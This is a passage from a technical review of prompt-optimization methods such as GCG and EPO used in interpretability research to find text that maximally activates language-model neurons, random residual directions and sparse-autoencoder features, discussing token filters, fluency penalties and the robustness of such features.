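Lists also depend on someone thinking of every related word. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) instead tested which tokens were too close to the target. They searched for four-token prompts that make the image generator Stable Diffusion draw a chosen kind of object, as judged by an image classifier. Before each filtered search, they ran each of the roughly 50,000 tokens alone as a prompt and barred those that gave the target class a log probability above −3.0 (a probability of about 5%). For dogs, a rule like this should catch "puppy", "labrador"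 and dog emojis without anyone listing them.

Their search had no access to gradients, so it applied the filter differently. It proposed a vector for each position, replaced it with the nearest permitted token, and scored the images that the resulting prompt produced. Because the related words were excluded, the nearest permitted token was sometimes far from the proposed vector.

Testing every token took a lot of computation, so Maus and colleagues applied the filter to only 32 classes, all of which they had already solved without it. A class counted as solved if the classifier ranked it first for at least three of five images. With the filter, the better of their two search methods solved 7 of 12 narrow classes and 12 of 20 broader ones, and the other method solved one class. Some of the better method's 13 failures may be due to chance, since a second run without the filter might also have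 missed a few classes. The unfiltered success rates, 18.5% for narrow classes and 42.0% for broader ones, are lower only because they cover hundreds of classes that were not chosen because they had been solved.

The filter made the search harder, but for 25 of the 32 classes, the better method still found a prompt that scored higher than both the class name and "a picture of a" followed by the name. The prompt for lizards was "louisiana argon hilton deta", and none of its four tokens produced a lizard alone. When the search can't use an obvious trigger, it may find a combination that people can't interpret. Maus and colleagues also used the same kind of filter when they made the search add tokens before "a picture of the ocean" to get an aircraft. It returned "pegasus yorkshire wwii", which is easier to interpret.

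The single-token test would take much less compute for a neuron, because it needs one short run of the model per token and no images. Each token would need some neutral text in front of it, because Sun and colleagues found that almost any token can cause a massive activation in first position.

### Restricting the search to English

Many GCG programs bar all non-ASCII tokens by default. This removes emojis, accented letters and most of the world's scripts, but leaves code and meaningless fragments of English. *Prompts have evil twins* used a stricter filter, running Llama's tokenizer over a collection of English text and barring every token that didn't occur in it, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000.

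They searched for prompts that make the chat model Vicuna respond as it does to an ordinary instruction. For each of 100 instructions, they collected 100 responses and ran GCG to find a prompt that made those responses as likely as possible. Without the filter, "Name two ways to aerate soil" became "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". The filter reduced the number of special characters in the prompts. The filtered prompt matched the original instruction more closely than the unfiltered one in 56% of cases, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

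Removing almost half the vocabulary did not measurably harm the match, but the fluency penalty tested in the same experiment did. Prompts found with the penalty beat those found without it only 30% of the time. The researchers did not ask people to rate the prompts, however, so the only evidence that the filter made them easier to understand is that they look less odd.

In one case, restricting the vocabulary did improve the score. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) searched for short prompts that describe a picture, using CLIP, a model that compares images with text. They then limited the search to tokens from a bank of artists' names and phrases that people use with image generators. They evaluated each prompt by generating images from it and measuring their similarity to the original picture with a larger CLIP model. The restriction raised the average similarity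 on all four image collections, by 0.005 to 0.029.

This does not contradict the rule that a filter can't raise the maximum, because Wen and colleagues scored the prompts with a different model from the one that guided the search. Tokens outside the bank may have raised the first model's score without describing the picture. The bank also contained knowledge about what works with image generators, including most of the phrases in one of the four collections, so any 100,000 ordinary phrases might not have helped as much.

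Banning word fragments does not by itself make a prompt readable. Melamed and colleagues trained a small model on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words, so GCG had no fragments to choose from. To imitate the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", it still produced a list that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "pinched waved glanced dancers". As with Pythia, the optimized prompts used rarer words than the originals and spread them more evenly (0.90 against 0.71, where 1 is perfectly even).

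The evidence is mixed on whether a reader can ignore the odd tokens and look only at the meaningful ones. In *Prompts have evil twins*, replacing tokens one at a time with a marker for unknown text generally changed the model's responses more in optimized prompts than in natural ones, and very few tokens had no effect. Melamed and colleagues' deletion test, by contrast, had found mostly filler. Some of the difference may be because replacement, unlike deletion, puts something new into the prompt.

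Melamed and colleagues labelled the parts of speech in optimized prompts for the story model and 17 others. Nouns were the most common overall, but in the models without chat training, the tokens that mattered most in the deletion test were most often punctuation marks. In the prompt that imitates the sentence about Tom, deleting the final full stop changed the output about six times as much as deleting the next most important word, "Bee". Natural prompts depend on punctuation in a similar way, probably because the last token strongly affects what the model predicts next. A filter that removes punctuation as noise would therefore remove tokens that also matter in normal text.

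Melamed and colleagues also used a simple classifier on the models' activations at the last token. It could tell optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, but did little better than chance at separating two sets of natural prompts. Prompts that produce almost the same output can evidently put the model in different internal states. They did not repeat this test with a token filter, so it is unknown whether restricting the search to an English vocabulary would bring those states closer to normal.

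### When the filter removes the answer

Each of these filters depends on an assumption about the target that is wrong for some neurons and features. Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo". That word would pass a filter that removes non-ASCII characters, but a vocabulary drawn from English text would probably exclude it. The search would then return "for example" and "i.e.", and a researcher would conclude that the neuron is specific to English. Another of their neurons responds partly to list markers such as "1:", which a filter that allows only whole words would exclude.

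Emojis can also carry meaning. In one of Wen and colleagues' prompts, an emoji stood for the picture's colours and the trees at its side. For a feature that detects programming code, the best prompt may consist entirely of brackets and semicolons. Shin and colleagues' ban on proper nouns would make the search fail for a feature that represents one person, because it excludes the person's name. Maus and colleagues' rule would bar the only useful token for any feature that fires on a single word.

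Excluding tokens does more harm when the target is internal than when it is an output. In the experiments on outputs, the researchers chose the target word or object and knew which words would reveal it. With an unfamiliar neuron, deciding in advance that punctuation is irrelevant means guessing part of the explanation. Special tokens, unreachable tokens and sequences that fail retokenization are safer to exclude, because ordinary text almost never contains them.

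The riskier filters can easily be checked against the dataset examples. If the passages that activate a neuron most strongly have barred tokens at or just before the point of highest activation, the filter has probably removed a real trigger. This check misses triggers that are absent from the sample, and finding those is one of the main reasons to run a search. A second search without the filter can find them. If it reaches a much higher activation with tokens that have something in common, such as one language or one kind of punctuation, the filter was probably hiding part of what the neuron does. If the extra activation comes from unrelated fragments, the filtered prompt is likely to be the better guide to what the neuron does.

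## January 2024: neurons as targets

In January 2024, Thompson and colleagues applied GCG to single neurons in a language model, then to directions in its residual stream. They relied mainly on a fluency penalty to keep the prompts readable, but they also needed a ban on the target word, regular restarts and many repeated runs. Even so, the prompts for one of the two neurons they studied closely stayed unreadable.

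Their model was Pythia-12B, the largest in a family of open models for research. It has 36 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers per position. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained it on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile.

### Eight penalties in one search

EPO uses eight fluency-penalty strengths at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, because no one knows in advance how fluent a prompt can be while still strongly activating a given neuron. The search may return gibberish if the penalty is too weak, or fluent text that hardly activates the neuron if it is too strong.

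Each round begins like a step of GCG. EPO takes eight 12-token prompts, which are random at the start, and makes 32 copies of each with one token swapped per copy, for 256 candidates. It measures each candidate's activation and cross-entropy once, then keeps the candidate with the highest score for each penalty strength $\lambda$, where the score is the activation minus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy. Two prompts from the paper show how the choice depends on $\lambda$. One ends in "number (so for example" and has an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. The other ends in "specific frequency, so for example" and has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. At $\lambda = 0.37$ they score 7.3 and 6.1, so EPO would keep the first. At $\lambda = 0.72$ they score 4.6 and 4.8, so it would keep the second, which is more fluent.

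One candidate can fill several of the eight places. When Thompson and colleagues instead required eight different prompts, about the simplest diversity rule possible, the results were substantially worse. The rule probably left some penalty strengths with a poor candidate without making the prompts very different from each other, since two prompts could satisfy it by differing in a single token.

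EPO and GCG both stalled often, so EPO restarts every 30 rounds of a 300-round run. At each restart, it draws a penalty strength at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps only the prompt that scores best at that strength, and builds all later prompts from it. The set of prompts is much worse right after a restart, but within 10 rounds it is usually substantially better at every level of fluency.

This kind of restart is fairly mild, because it brings in no new random text. It also favours fluent prompts. About 94% of draws give a penalty above 1, and in the example above even the smallest possible draw would keep the more fluent prompt. Thompson and colleagues left close study of EPO's design to later work, so their results don't show how much the restarts contributed.

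They shortlisted the best 512 tokens at each position, compared with 32 in their work on adversarial attacks. In their rough experience, the shorter list made the search converge faster but gave much less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it during the run.

### Banning the target word

Their first targets were output tokens. For a target token $g$, the search maximized the margin

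$$a(t) = m(t)_g - \max_{i \neq g} m(t)_i$$

Here $m(t)_i$ is the score the model gives token $i$ as the next token after prompt $t$. A positive margin means that the model assigns the highest next-token probability to $g$.

Thompson and colleagues banned the target token's letters, in upper and lower case, to stop the search from repeating the token. The ban worked for "dog", but the search found substitutes. Its more fluent prompts began with "animaux", French for "animals". A less fluent one, "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", reached a margin of 3.24. Testing each token alone, as Maus and colleagues had done for images, might have caught "canine".

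A ban on letters can also exclude too much. For the target "AI", the same kind of ban rules out "said", "rain" and every other word with those two letters in a row.

Some of the prompts do reveal a context the model associates with the target. For "grand", one prompt was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", presumably because "grand opening" would fit next.

### What fluency costs for different neurons

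Thompson and colleagues then ran EPO once on each of six neurons, which they chose by number to avoid cherry-picking. L2.N0 means neuron 0 in layer 2. They report fluency as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 100 corresponds to a cross-entropy of 4.6.

| Neuron | Best activation with perplexity below 100 | Highest activation | Perplexity at highest activation |
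|---|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| L7.N1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| L12.N2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| L17.N3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |
| L22.N4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,666 |
| L27.N5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,559 |

The fluent prompts reached from 6% to 84% of the highest activation, which supports the decision to try several penalties. Because each neuron had only one run, some of the differences may be due to chance.

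The prompts for one neuron also resemble each other closely. For L17.N3, eight of the twelve listed prompts contain "hit on TV, streaming online" and differ mainly in whether they begin with a word like "Theater", "Books" or "Museum". These eight probably share an ancestor, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight. Cardoso and colleagues later noticed the same convergence on minor variants when they ran EPO on SAE features.

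The three strongest prompts for L17.N3 are also the least fluent. They lack the shared phrase but mention The CW and ABC, both American television networks, so two different wordings support the guess that this neuron has something to do with television. Discarding every high-perplexity prompt would remove the second wording.

To find out which tokens mattered, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements from the gradient shortlist at each position and recorded the highest and lowest activations that resulted. If even the best replacement lowers the activation a lot, the exact token is important. If only the worst one does, many tokens would work there. The layer 2 neuron depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones. This check can expose filler, but it can miss a trigger that has a backup elsewhere in the prompt, because replacing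 either one leaves the other in place.

### Sixty runs on the "example" neuron

L10.N5 received much more attention, with 60 runs that took more than three hours in total on one graphics card. Each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, each run's best ranged from 0 to 8.6, so at least one run found no fluent prompt that activated the neuron. Every run used restarts and all eight penalties, but a single run was still unreliable.

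Above an activation of 5, nearly all the prompts contained phrases that introduce examples, such as these:

| Phrase in the prompt | Kind | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| so for example | ordinary | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| (eg | ordinary | 5.93 | 4.95 |
| ejemplo | Spanish | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| Exsample | misspelling | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| For exampl, | misspelling | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| ie example, if | stacked | 6.71 | 3.81 |
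| example f.ie. | stacked | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| for EX'd example | stacked | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| example, | highest found | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The neuron also responds strongly to misspellings such as "exmaple", which is a good argument for searching, because a researcher would have to scan a great deal of text to find them. Misspellings presumably split into different tokens from the correct word, so the neuron seems to recognize something broader than one token. A search limited to correctly spelled English would have missed this.

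Thompson and colleagues also compared the results with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to average for real text, EPO's activations were 1 to 1.5 higher. The gain from searching therefore did not come entirely from gibberish, at least for a neuron searched with 60 runs.

### Whether stacked triggers explain anything

Some triggers stack several such phrases, as in "ie for example", which Thompson and colleagues take as evidence that each added phrase raises the activation. They suggest that "example f.ie." exploits circuitry that responds to both "example" and "i.e."

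This is plausible, but the published prompts are weak evidence for it. The ordinary "so for example" scored higher than the stacked "ie example, if", and almost as high as "example f.ie." The highest activation came from a prompt with only one such phrase, "example,", after a jumble that included "column", a percent sign and a closing bracket. The words before each phrase also differ between prompts and may account for much of the variation. A fairer test would remove one phrase at a time, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and check whether the activation falls.

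If it did fall, the stacked prompt would help show how the neuron computes its activation, but it would still be a poor guide to what the neuron normally does. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) raised this problem for image models in *Curve Detectors*. An optimized image may activate a neuron more than any natural image does, and the neuron could behave quite differently at ordinary levels. They therefore sampled photographs at every activation level for one neuron and labelled more than 800 of them by hand. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the weaker ones mostly from flat, broken or badly oriented curves. For that neuron, the extreme images were a reasonable guide to the rest.

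L10.N5, by contrast, also responds to unrelated text at lower levels, so a prompt that reaches 8 or 10 shows only what activates it at the top of its range. How much this matters depends on how often the neuron reaches the top. Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation level by its frequency to estimate its contribution to their neuron's total output. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of that total, even though strong activations were very rare. Thompson and colleagues did not make this calculation for L10.N5. If ordinary text seldom takes it above 5, unrelated text could account for most of its effect on the model, and "example neuron" would describe only a small part of what it does.

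Language models have other units whose meaning changes with the activation level. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found that different topics often occupy different ranges of activation in the same component of the residual stream, which they also call a neuron. In one component of a Llama model, news stories near the middle of the range were mostly about chips and other technology, while those near the top mixed technology with business, such as pricing for wireless internet. A search for the maximum would move toward the mixed stories. The ranges overlapped much more in early layers and in components that were less important for the topics, so activation ranges would not always separate the meanings cleanly.

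A maximizer can score very high without being degenerate. In Cammarata and colleagues' work, simple drawings of curves raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and the drawings were still curves. But a high score doesn't prove that the maximizer is a better example of the concept. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimized image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper attributes this to directions in the model that respond to faces, and explicitly does not conclude that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

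"Ie for example" is useful as a list of triggers, provided that the reader takes it apart again.

### A neuron that stayed unreadable

The strongest prompts for L3.N1000 mixed component words, list markers and "depending". The search had not obviously stalled, since it found prompts with higher activation than the strongest dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6 and a cross-entropy of 4.3. The fluency penalty could not have prevented this mixture, because each of those triggers occurs in normal text.

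The neuron's depth may explain some of the difference from L10.N5. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined seven smaller Pythia models and found that neurons in early layers tend to fire on many unrelated short phrases. Their measurements suggest that this is especially true of roughly the first quarter of the layers. Layer 3 of Pythia-12B falls in that quarter, while layer 10 lies just beyond it. In middle layers they found neurons that respond to a broader context, such as one that fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other languages. Two neurons are too few to establish that depth caused the difference.

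Their work also shows why a single early neuron may have no sensible maximizer. A model can recognize "social security" as one expression by using several neurons that all fire on it but otherwise fire on different things. Gurnee and colleagues found three such neurons in one layer. Some unrelated phrases activated them more than "social security" did, but the sum of the three separated the expression almost perfectly from everything else. A search on the sum would therefore have a much better chance of finding the expression than a search on any one neuron, which would mostly collect the unrelated phrases.

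Consistent results can also mislead. In another early neuron, 16 of the 20 strongest examples from 10 billion tokens were on the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", although the neuron also fires on a wide variety of other phrases. A search that returned only that fragment would have found a real peak but given a badly incomplete explanation of the neuron. The prompts for L3.N1000 were visibly mixed, which gave the researchers a reason not to label it.

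Thompson and colleagues proposed adding a diversity term like those used for images, which might also help the search find prompts that activate a neuron less than maximally. They were most interested in prompts that activate the same target through different parts of the model, since two prompts with different words may still activate it through the same parts. Their method already produced some variety by accident, because runs from different starting prompts stalled in different places. They also proposed searching on SAE features, which other researchers took up later in 2024.

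### Random directions and the scale of the target

To test the method on more targets, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random vectors in each of seven layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28), for a total of 350 directions. For each vector $v$, the search maximized its alignment with the residual stream $x_L$ at layer $L$, after normalizing the stream by its mean and standard deviation:

$$a(t) = \left(\frac{x_L(t) - \mu_{x_L}}{\sigma_{x_L}}\right)^{\!\top} v$$

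The raw values are hard to compare, since some directions are much easier to align with than others. For every direction, the researchers therefore ran the model on 1,024 prompts made of random tokens, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the resulting alignments. They then reported each result as a number of standard deviations above that mean:

$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

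If the alignment of random prompts averages 0 for two directions, with a standard deviation of 5 for the first and 20 for the second, then an alignment of 100 gives $z = 20$ for the first but only $z = 5$ for the second.

"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest alignments. When the comparison included only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average for real text, the results were broadly similar, with the scan slightly ahead. EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from text that people would hardly ever write. However, the most fluent prompts within three standard deviations of the best alignment had a range of cross-entropy very similar to that of the Pile.

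The scan also takes less compute when there are many targets, because one pass over the text serves all of them. An EPO run tests 256 candidates of 12 tokens in each of 300 rounds, or about 0.9 million tokens, ignoring the backward passes. By that rough count, a scan of 100 million tokens takes less compute than separate EPO runs once there are more than about 110 targets. For one neuron, EPO takes far less.

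A random direction has no known meaning, so these results measure how well the search raises a score, not how well it explains anything. Even readable prompts would not show that the search had found an explanation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of a set of neurons and random directions. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. But the patterns changed with the dataset. One neuron's top sentences were about the meanings of songs in a collection of Quora questions, dated historical events in Wikipedia, and people taking things out of pockets and cases in novels. A prompt search is not limited to one dataset, but it can still get stuck on one such pattern and return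 a result that seems to explain the neuron clearly.

Standardizing against random prompts compares a prompt with gibberish, so a high $z$ doesn't show that the prompt activates the target more strongly than ordinary text does. The method also works less well for features that are usually inactive than for directions whose values vary from prompt to prompt. If a feature is zero on all 1,024 random prompts, the standard deviation is zero and $z$ is undefined. Work from 2025 onward mostly avoids both problems by comparing a prompt with the activations that real text reaches.

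The search used the raw alignment, and the score $z$ was for reporting results. Doubling the length of $v$ would double every alignment and leave $z$ unchanged, but it would halve the effect of the fluency penalty. This is why Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings assume a target on the same scale as the cross-entropy.

L10.N5 meets that condition, with activations up to about 10 and cross-entropies between roughly 3 and 10. Suppose a swap raises the cross-entropy from 4 to 8. The weakest of the eight penalties lowers the score by 0.4 and the strongest by 40, so the search covers the range from giving fluency almost no weight to never sacrificing it. If a target peaked at 1,000, even the strongest penalty would subtract only 4% of the maximum, and the search would return eight prompts much like those from plain GCG. If a target never exceeded 0.1, even the weakest penalty would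 outweigh any possible gain, and the search would return fluent text that may have nothing to do with the target.

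## 2024–2025: sparse-autoencoder features as targets

Thompson and colleagues found different triggers mixed together in the prompts for neuron L3.N1000. A fluency penalty or token filter could not have separated them, but changing the target from neurons to SAE features might. In 2024, Shabalin and colleagues ran a version of EPO on SAE features in two small models, and most of the prompts matched what they expected the features to detect. Later work gives reasons to be more careful about what such prompts show.

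### Why a feature should have one kind of trigger

A neuron and an SAE feature both begin by reading the model's vector $x$ along some direction $w$. Suppose $x$ is roughly a sum of features, as the SAE assumes. Leaving normalization aside,

$$w^\top x \approx \sum_j f_j\,(w^\top v_j) + w^\top b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each term in the sum is the strength of one feature, $f_j$, multiplied by the overlap between its direction and $w$. A polysemantic neuron has a large overlap with several unrelated features. The search can raise the score by adding any of them to the prompt, and the prompt usually has room for more than one, so the maximizer becomes a mixture. SAE training favours directions that each account for one recurring pattern. If training succeeds, only one overlap is large, and the search can reach a high score only through that pattern.

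There is good evidence that features are cleaner than neurons on ordinary text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) compared 100 random features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. The features' activations were significantly more interpretable on average, and more specific to the concept in question. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. These results are for text that people wrote, and a maximizer may look nothing like such text.

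Small overlaps with other features can together add a lot to the target's score. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other in that space, so the overlaps can't all be zero. If ten other features each have a strength of 40 and an overlap of 0.1 with the target, together they add 40 to the target's score, as much as the target's own concept would add at a strength of 40.

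Overlaps between features should rarely add up to much in ordinary text, and training adjusts the SAE to ignore the usual amount of interference. But a prompt search tries text that training never covered and keeps whatever scores well, including text with unusual combinations of features whose overlaps do add up. In principle, interference could therefore inflate high scores, in addition to misleading the search at low scores as Cardoso and colleagues describe.

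### Larger moves and more natural candidates

Shabalin and colleagues started with Thompson and colleagues' code and GPT-2 Small. They arbitrarily picked feature 234 in layer 10, which seemed to respond to text about legalizing or decriminalizing something. The first run returned a mostly readable prompt that activated the feature more than any passage in their dataset sample. That maximum was easier to beat because the sample had only about 3 million tokens, compared with the 500 million that Thompson and colleagues used for the "example" neuron.

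They wrote their own version of EPO for Gemma 1 2B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and used it to target features in layer 12. It kept eight prompts of 20 tokens, with fluency penalties from 1 to 20, and tested 128 candidates per penalty in each of 750 iterations. Each run tested 768,000 candidates, ten times as many as a run by Thompson and colleagues, and took about five minutes.

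They also changed how the search makes a candidate:

- It draws each new token according to the model's own predictions from the text before it. A random temperature between 0 and 2 sets how closely the draw follows those predictions.
- In one case out of five, it ignores the gradient shortlist and relies on the predictions alone.
- Besides the token it always replaces, it replaces each token with a probability of 1.5 divided by the prompt's length. On average that adds about 1.5 changes per candidate.
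- In one case out of ten, it also moves a token to another position.

The first two changes partly serve the same purpose as the penalty, because they make the candidates more natural before any penalty applies. The last two let the search reach prompts that single swaps can't, such as those that need a word made of two tokens. But Shabalin and colleagues published no runs without these changes, and their search also had ten times as many candidates, so their results don't show which change helped.

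### Readable prompts and a corrected guess

Shabalin and colleagues took most of the Gemma features from their earlier research, choosing ones they expected to give interesting results. Some had a simple topic, such as animals and animal shelters. Others were more abstract, such as one that responded to "and" between two opposites, as in "left and right", and another that responded to a request to translate from English. Several concerned refusals, for instance officials who decline to release sensitive information. The prompts mostly matched these descriptions. The group showed every feature they had deliberately tried, except two whose prompts were very offensive, and added a random sample of 400.

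The most useful result concerned feature 10681. From the dataset examples, the researchers had taken it to mean that something is prohibited. The optimized prompts were more about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong. This unexpected result is better evidence for the method than a prompt that confirms an existing label. Still, the optimized prompts could be misleading, rather than the dataset examples. The researchers could have settled the matter by testing the feature on sentences about meetings with no prohibition and on prohibitions with no meeting, but they reported no such test.

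Other prompts were less helpful. The strongest prompts for a feature that responds to "quite" mostly repeated the word. A feature for warnings about explicit material depended on only a few tokens immediately before the scored one. A stronger fluency penalty could make the rest of the prompt read better, but the added text did not help explain the feature. For the two features that the researchers removed, the search had produced incoherent obscenities, so switching to SAE features did not reliably remove gibberish.

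Shabalin and colleagues judged the matches themselves, knowing the dataset examples and the existing labels. Nobody read the prompts without that knowledge, and outside raters did not evaluate SAE maximizers until 2026. Cardoso and colleagues describe the prompts as "moderately interpretable," which seems about right. These results do not show that neurons in the same models would have done worse, because Shabalin's group did not search on any.

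### A dot product is not an activation

The Gemma search maximized $v_i^\top x$, the dot product of the residual stream $x$ with the feature's decoder direction $v_i$, rather than the SAE's own activation, $f_i = \sigma(w_i^\top x + b_i)$. Here $w_i$ is row $i$ of the encoder matrix and $b_i$ is the feature's offset. Cardoso and colleagues maximize $f_i$ directly.

The offset is the same for every prompt, so leaving it out changes which prompts count as active but not which one scores highest. Suppose $w_i$ equals $v_i$, the offset is −30, and $\sigma$ turns negative values into zero. Prompts with dot products of 10 and 25 then both have an activation of 0. The search can still increase the dot product while the feature is inactive, whereas the activation would give it no gradient. But a researcher who sees only the dot product may mistake 25 for a moderate response when the feature is inactive.

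In practice $w_i$ and $v_i$ also differ, which can change which prompt scores highest. Training can tilt the encoder direction $w_i$ away from features that overlap with the target, so that it detects the target with less interference. A search on $v_i^\top x$ lacks this correction, so its score includes the full contribution of the overlapping features.

Shabalin and colleagues chose the dot product because it puts all features on the same scale, which makes the settings easier to tune. This is a reasonable way to match a penalty to a target, but it has a drawback that probably shows in their results for feature 5373. This feature responds to a token repeated several times in a row, yet one of its highest-scoring prompts contained "shenan", presumably the start of "shenanigans", only once. The researchers suspected that the search had picked a token with a strong direct effect on the output,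 meaning that the feature's direction raises the model's score for "shenan" as the next token.

Gemma uses the same embeddings for input and output, so a direction's effect on output tokens can also matter when those tokens appear in the prompt. If $v_i$ raises the output score of "shenan", the embedding of "shenan" points partly along $v_i$. Putting the token in the prompt adds this embedding to the residual stream before any layer can detect a repetition. Whatever remains of it at layer 12 counts toward the dot product. This explanation is an inference, but it would also explain "unwarran", which appeared in prompts for a feature that responds to "hmm" and which that feature's direction also promotes.

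Rescoring the finished prompts with $f_i$ would take little compute and expose many such cases. A token filter could instead exclude the tokens that the direction promotes most, but it would remove real triggers whenever a feature both responds to a word and predicts it.

### Activating two features at once

A search on a polysemantic neuron mixes concepts by accident. Shabalin and colleagues also tried to mix two on purpose, by making GPT-2 Small's legalization feature and a feature that responds to Wonder Woman fire on the same token. The best they could write by hand was a sentence in which "Wonder-" activated one feature and "weed" activated the other.

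A plain sum of the two activations, $a + b$, is a poor target for this. The search can earn the whole score from whichever feature is easier, and a swap that gains 3 on one feature while losing 2 on the other counts as progress. Taking the larger of the two is worse, since the other feature then has no effect. Taking the smaller one does demand both, but it ignores any gain in the stronger feature until the weaker one has caught up. After trying all three, they settled on

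$$J(t) = \left(r_a^{0.1} + r_b^{0.1}\right)^{10}, \qquad r_a = \max(0,\ a(t)+c), \quad r_b = \max(0,\ b(t)+c)$$

This is the $L_{0.1}$ norm of the two shifted activations. The small exponent makes the first units of each activation worth far more than later ones. With $c = 0$, three prompts with the same total score very differently:

| Activations | Sum | $L_{0.1}$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 20 |
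| 19 and 1 | 20 | about 4,970 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 10,240 |

The offset $c$ lets a slightly negative activation still provide a gradient, and the cut-off at zero stops a very negative one from ruling out an otherwise good prompt. Setting $c = 5$ removes most of the pressure toward balance, since the uneven pair of 20 and 0 scores about 11,800 and the even pair scores 15,360.

The search found prompts that activated both features strongly on one token, although neither feature reached its own maximum. It worked only when the fluency penalty was very weak. A single word rarely expresses both concepts, so a prompt that combines them will be unusual, and a normal penalty would rule it out. Cardoso and colleagues later extended their own method to pairs of features.

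The result shows that a few tokens of odd text can put two unrelated concepts in one position of the residual stream. This is a concern for interpretability because a search on a single feature can produce the same sort of text, and a reader could not easily tell which part of it relates to the target feature.

### How easily unrelated text activates a feature

Li and colleagues (2025) measured how stable SAE features are under small, deliberate changes to a text. For each test, they took two sentences on unrelated subjects, such as art and technology. They chose features that were active on the second sentence and inactive on the first, then used a form of GCG to make small changes to the first.

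In the first version of the study, 56% to 63% of attempts switched the chosen feature on, across Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Switching a feature off was easier and succeeded in 82% to 91% of attempts. The revised version, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), allowed only one token to change and covered more models and texts. Even so, over 60% of the selected features could change state, and about 90% could be switched off.

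The models seemed to lose little of the original meaning. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read broad properties from the activations, such as whether a headline is about business. After the changes, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often. The SAE features had changed much more than the information the classifiers could read.

This undermines the idea that a feature fires only on its own concept, but it is weaker evidence against maximizers than the success rates suggest. Success meant any activation above zero. A prompt search looks for the highest activation, and interference that can lift a feature just above zero may add little near the feature's maximum. The revised study prints four examples of features that changed from off to on. In each, the edited sentence moved the feature from below 8,000th place in the SAE's ranking into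 the top 22, but the feature ranked higher on the sentence that had originally activated it. These are only four examples, chosen for display, and they give ranks rather than activations, but they fit the view that unrelated text more often produces a moderate response than a maximal one.

Some of the search's successes may not be SAE errors. In one example, which targeted a set of features instead of one, adding "UAV AMC algorithms" to a sentence about Islamic architecture made its features resemble those of a sentence about self-driving vehicles. Unmanned aerial vehicles and algorithms are closely related to self-driving vehicles, so an SAE that responds to them is responding correctly. The response to other changes, such as adding the programming term "setImageBitmap" to a sentence about philosophical scepticism, is much harder to justify.

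Li and colleagues also tested 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. None of the selected features switched on or off. This is weak evidence about switching features on, because the test used the least active features, which deliberate attacks had also failed to activate, probably because many never fire on anything. It is stronger evidence about switching features off, because deliberate changes had turned off the most active features in 23% to 34% of attempts in the first version. The overall set of active features was less stable, with about 30% of it changing after one synonym.

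The researchers say their results are not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest that such attacks could help identify unreliable features. For prompt search, this is a reason to distrust prompts that activate a feature only weakly. Replacing a prompt's words with synonyms would be a further check. If the activation persists, it probably depends on the meaning, while a sharp drop suggests it depends on particular tokens, which may be what the feature detects.

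### The missing comparison with neurons

No published experiment seems to have run the same prompt search on neurons and SAE features of one language model and compared how well people understood the results. The closest test is on images. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimized images for single channels in one layer of an image generator and for SAE features of the same layer. They report a clear advantage for the features. Optimizing for one feature produced diagonal strokes from every starting point, and its dataset examples had no object in common but turned out to share a diagonal composition. Another feature produced human figures under two of the three conditions tested. The raw channels mostly produced fragments or noise.

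The comparison is limited because the researchers judged the images by eye, presented only a few cases in detail, and tuned the penalties separately for the two kinds of target. Changing the target also did not remove the need for other constraints. The search produced noise for both kinds when it did not start from an image already pushed toward the target.

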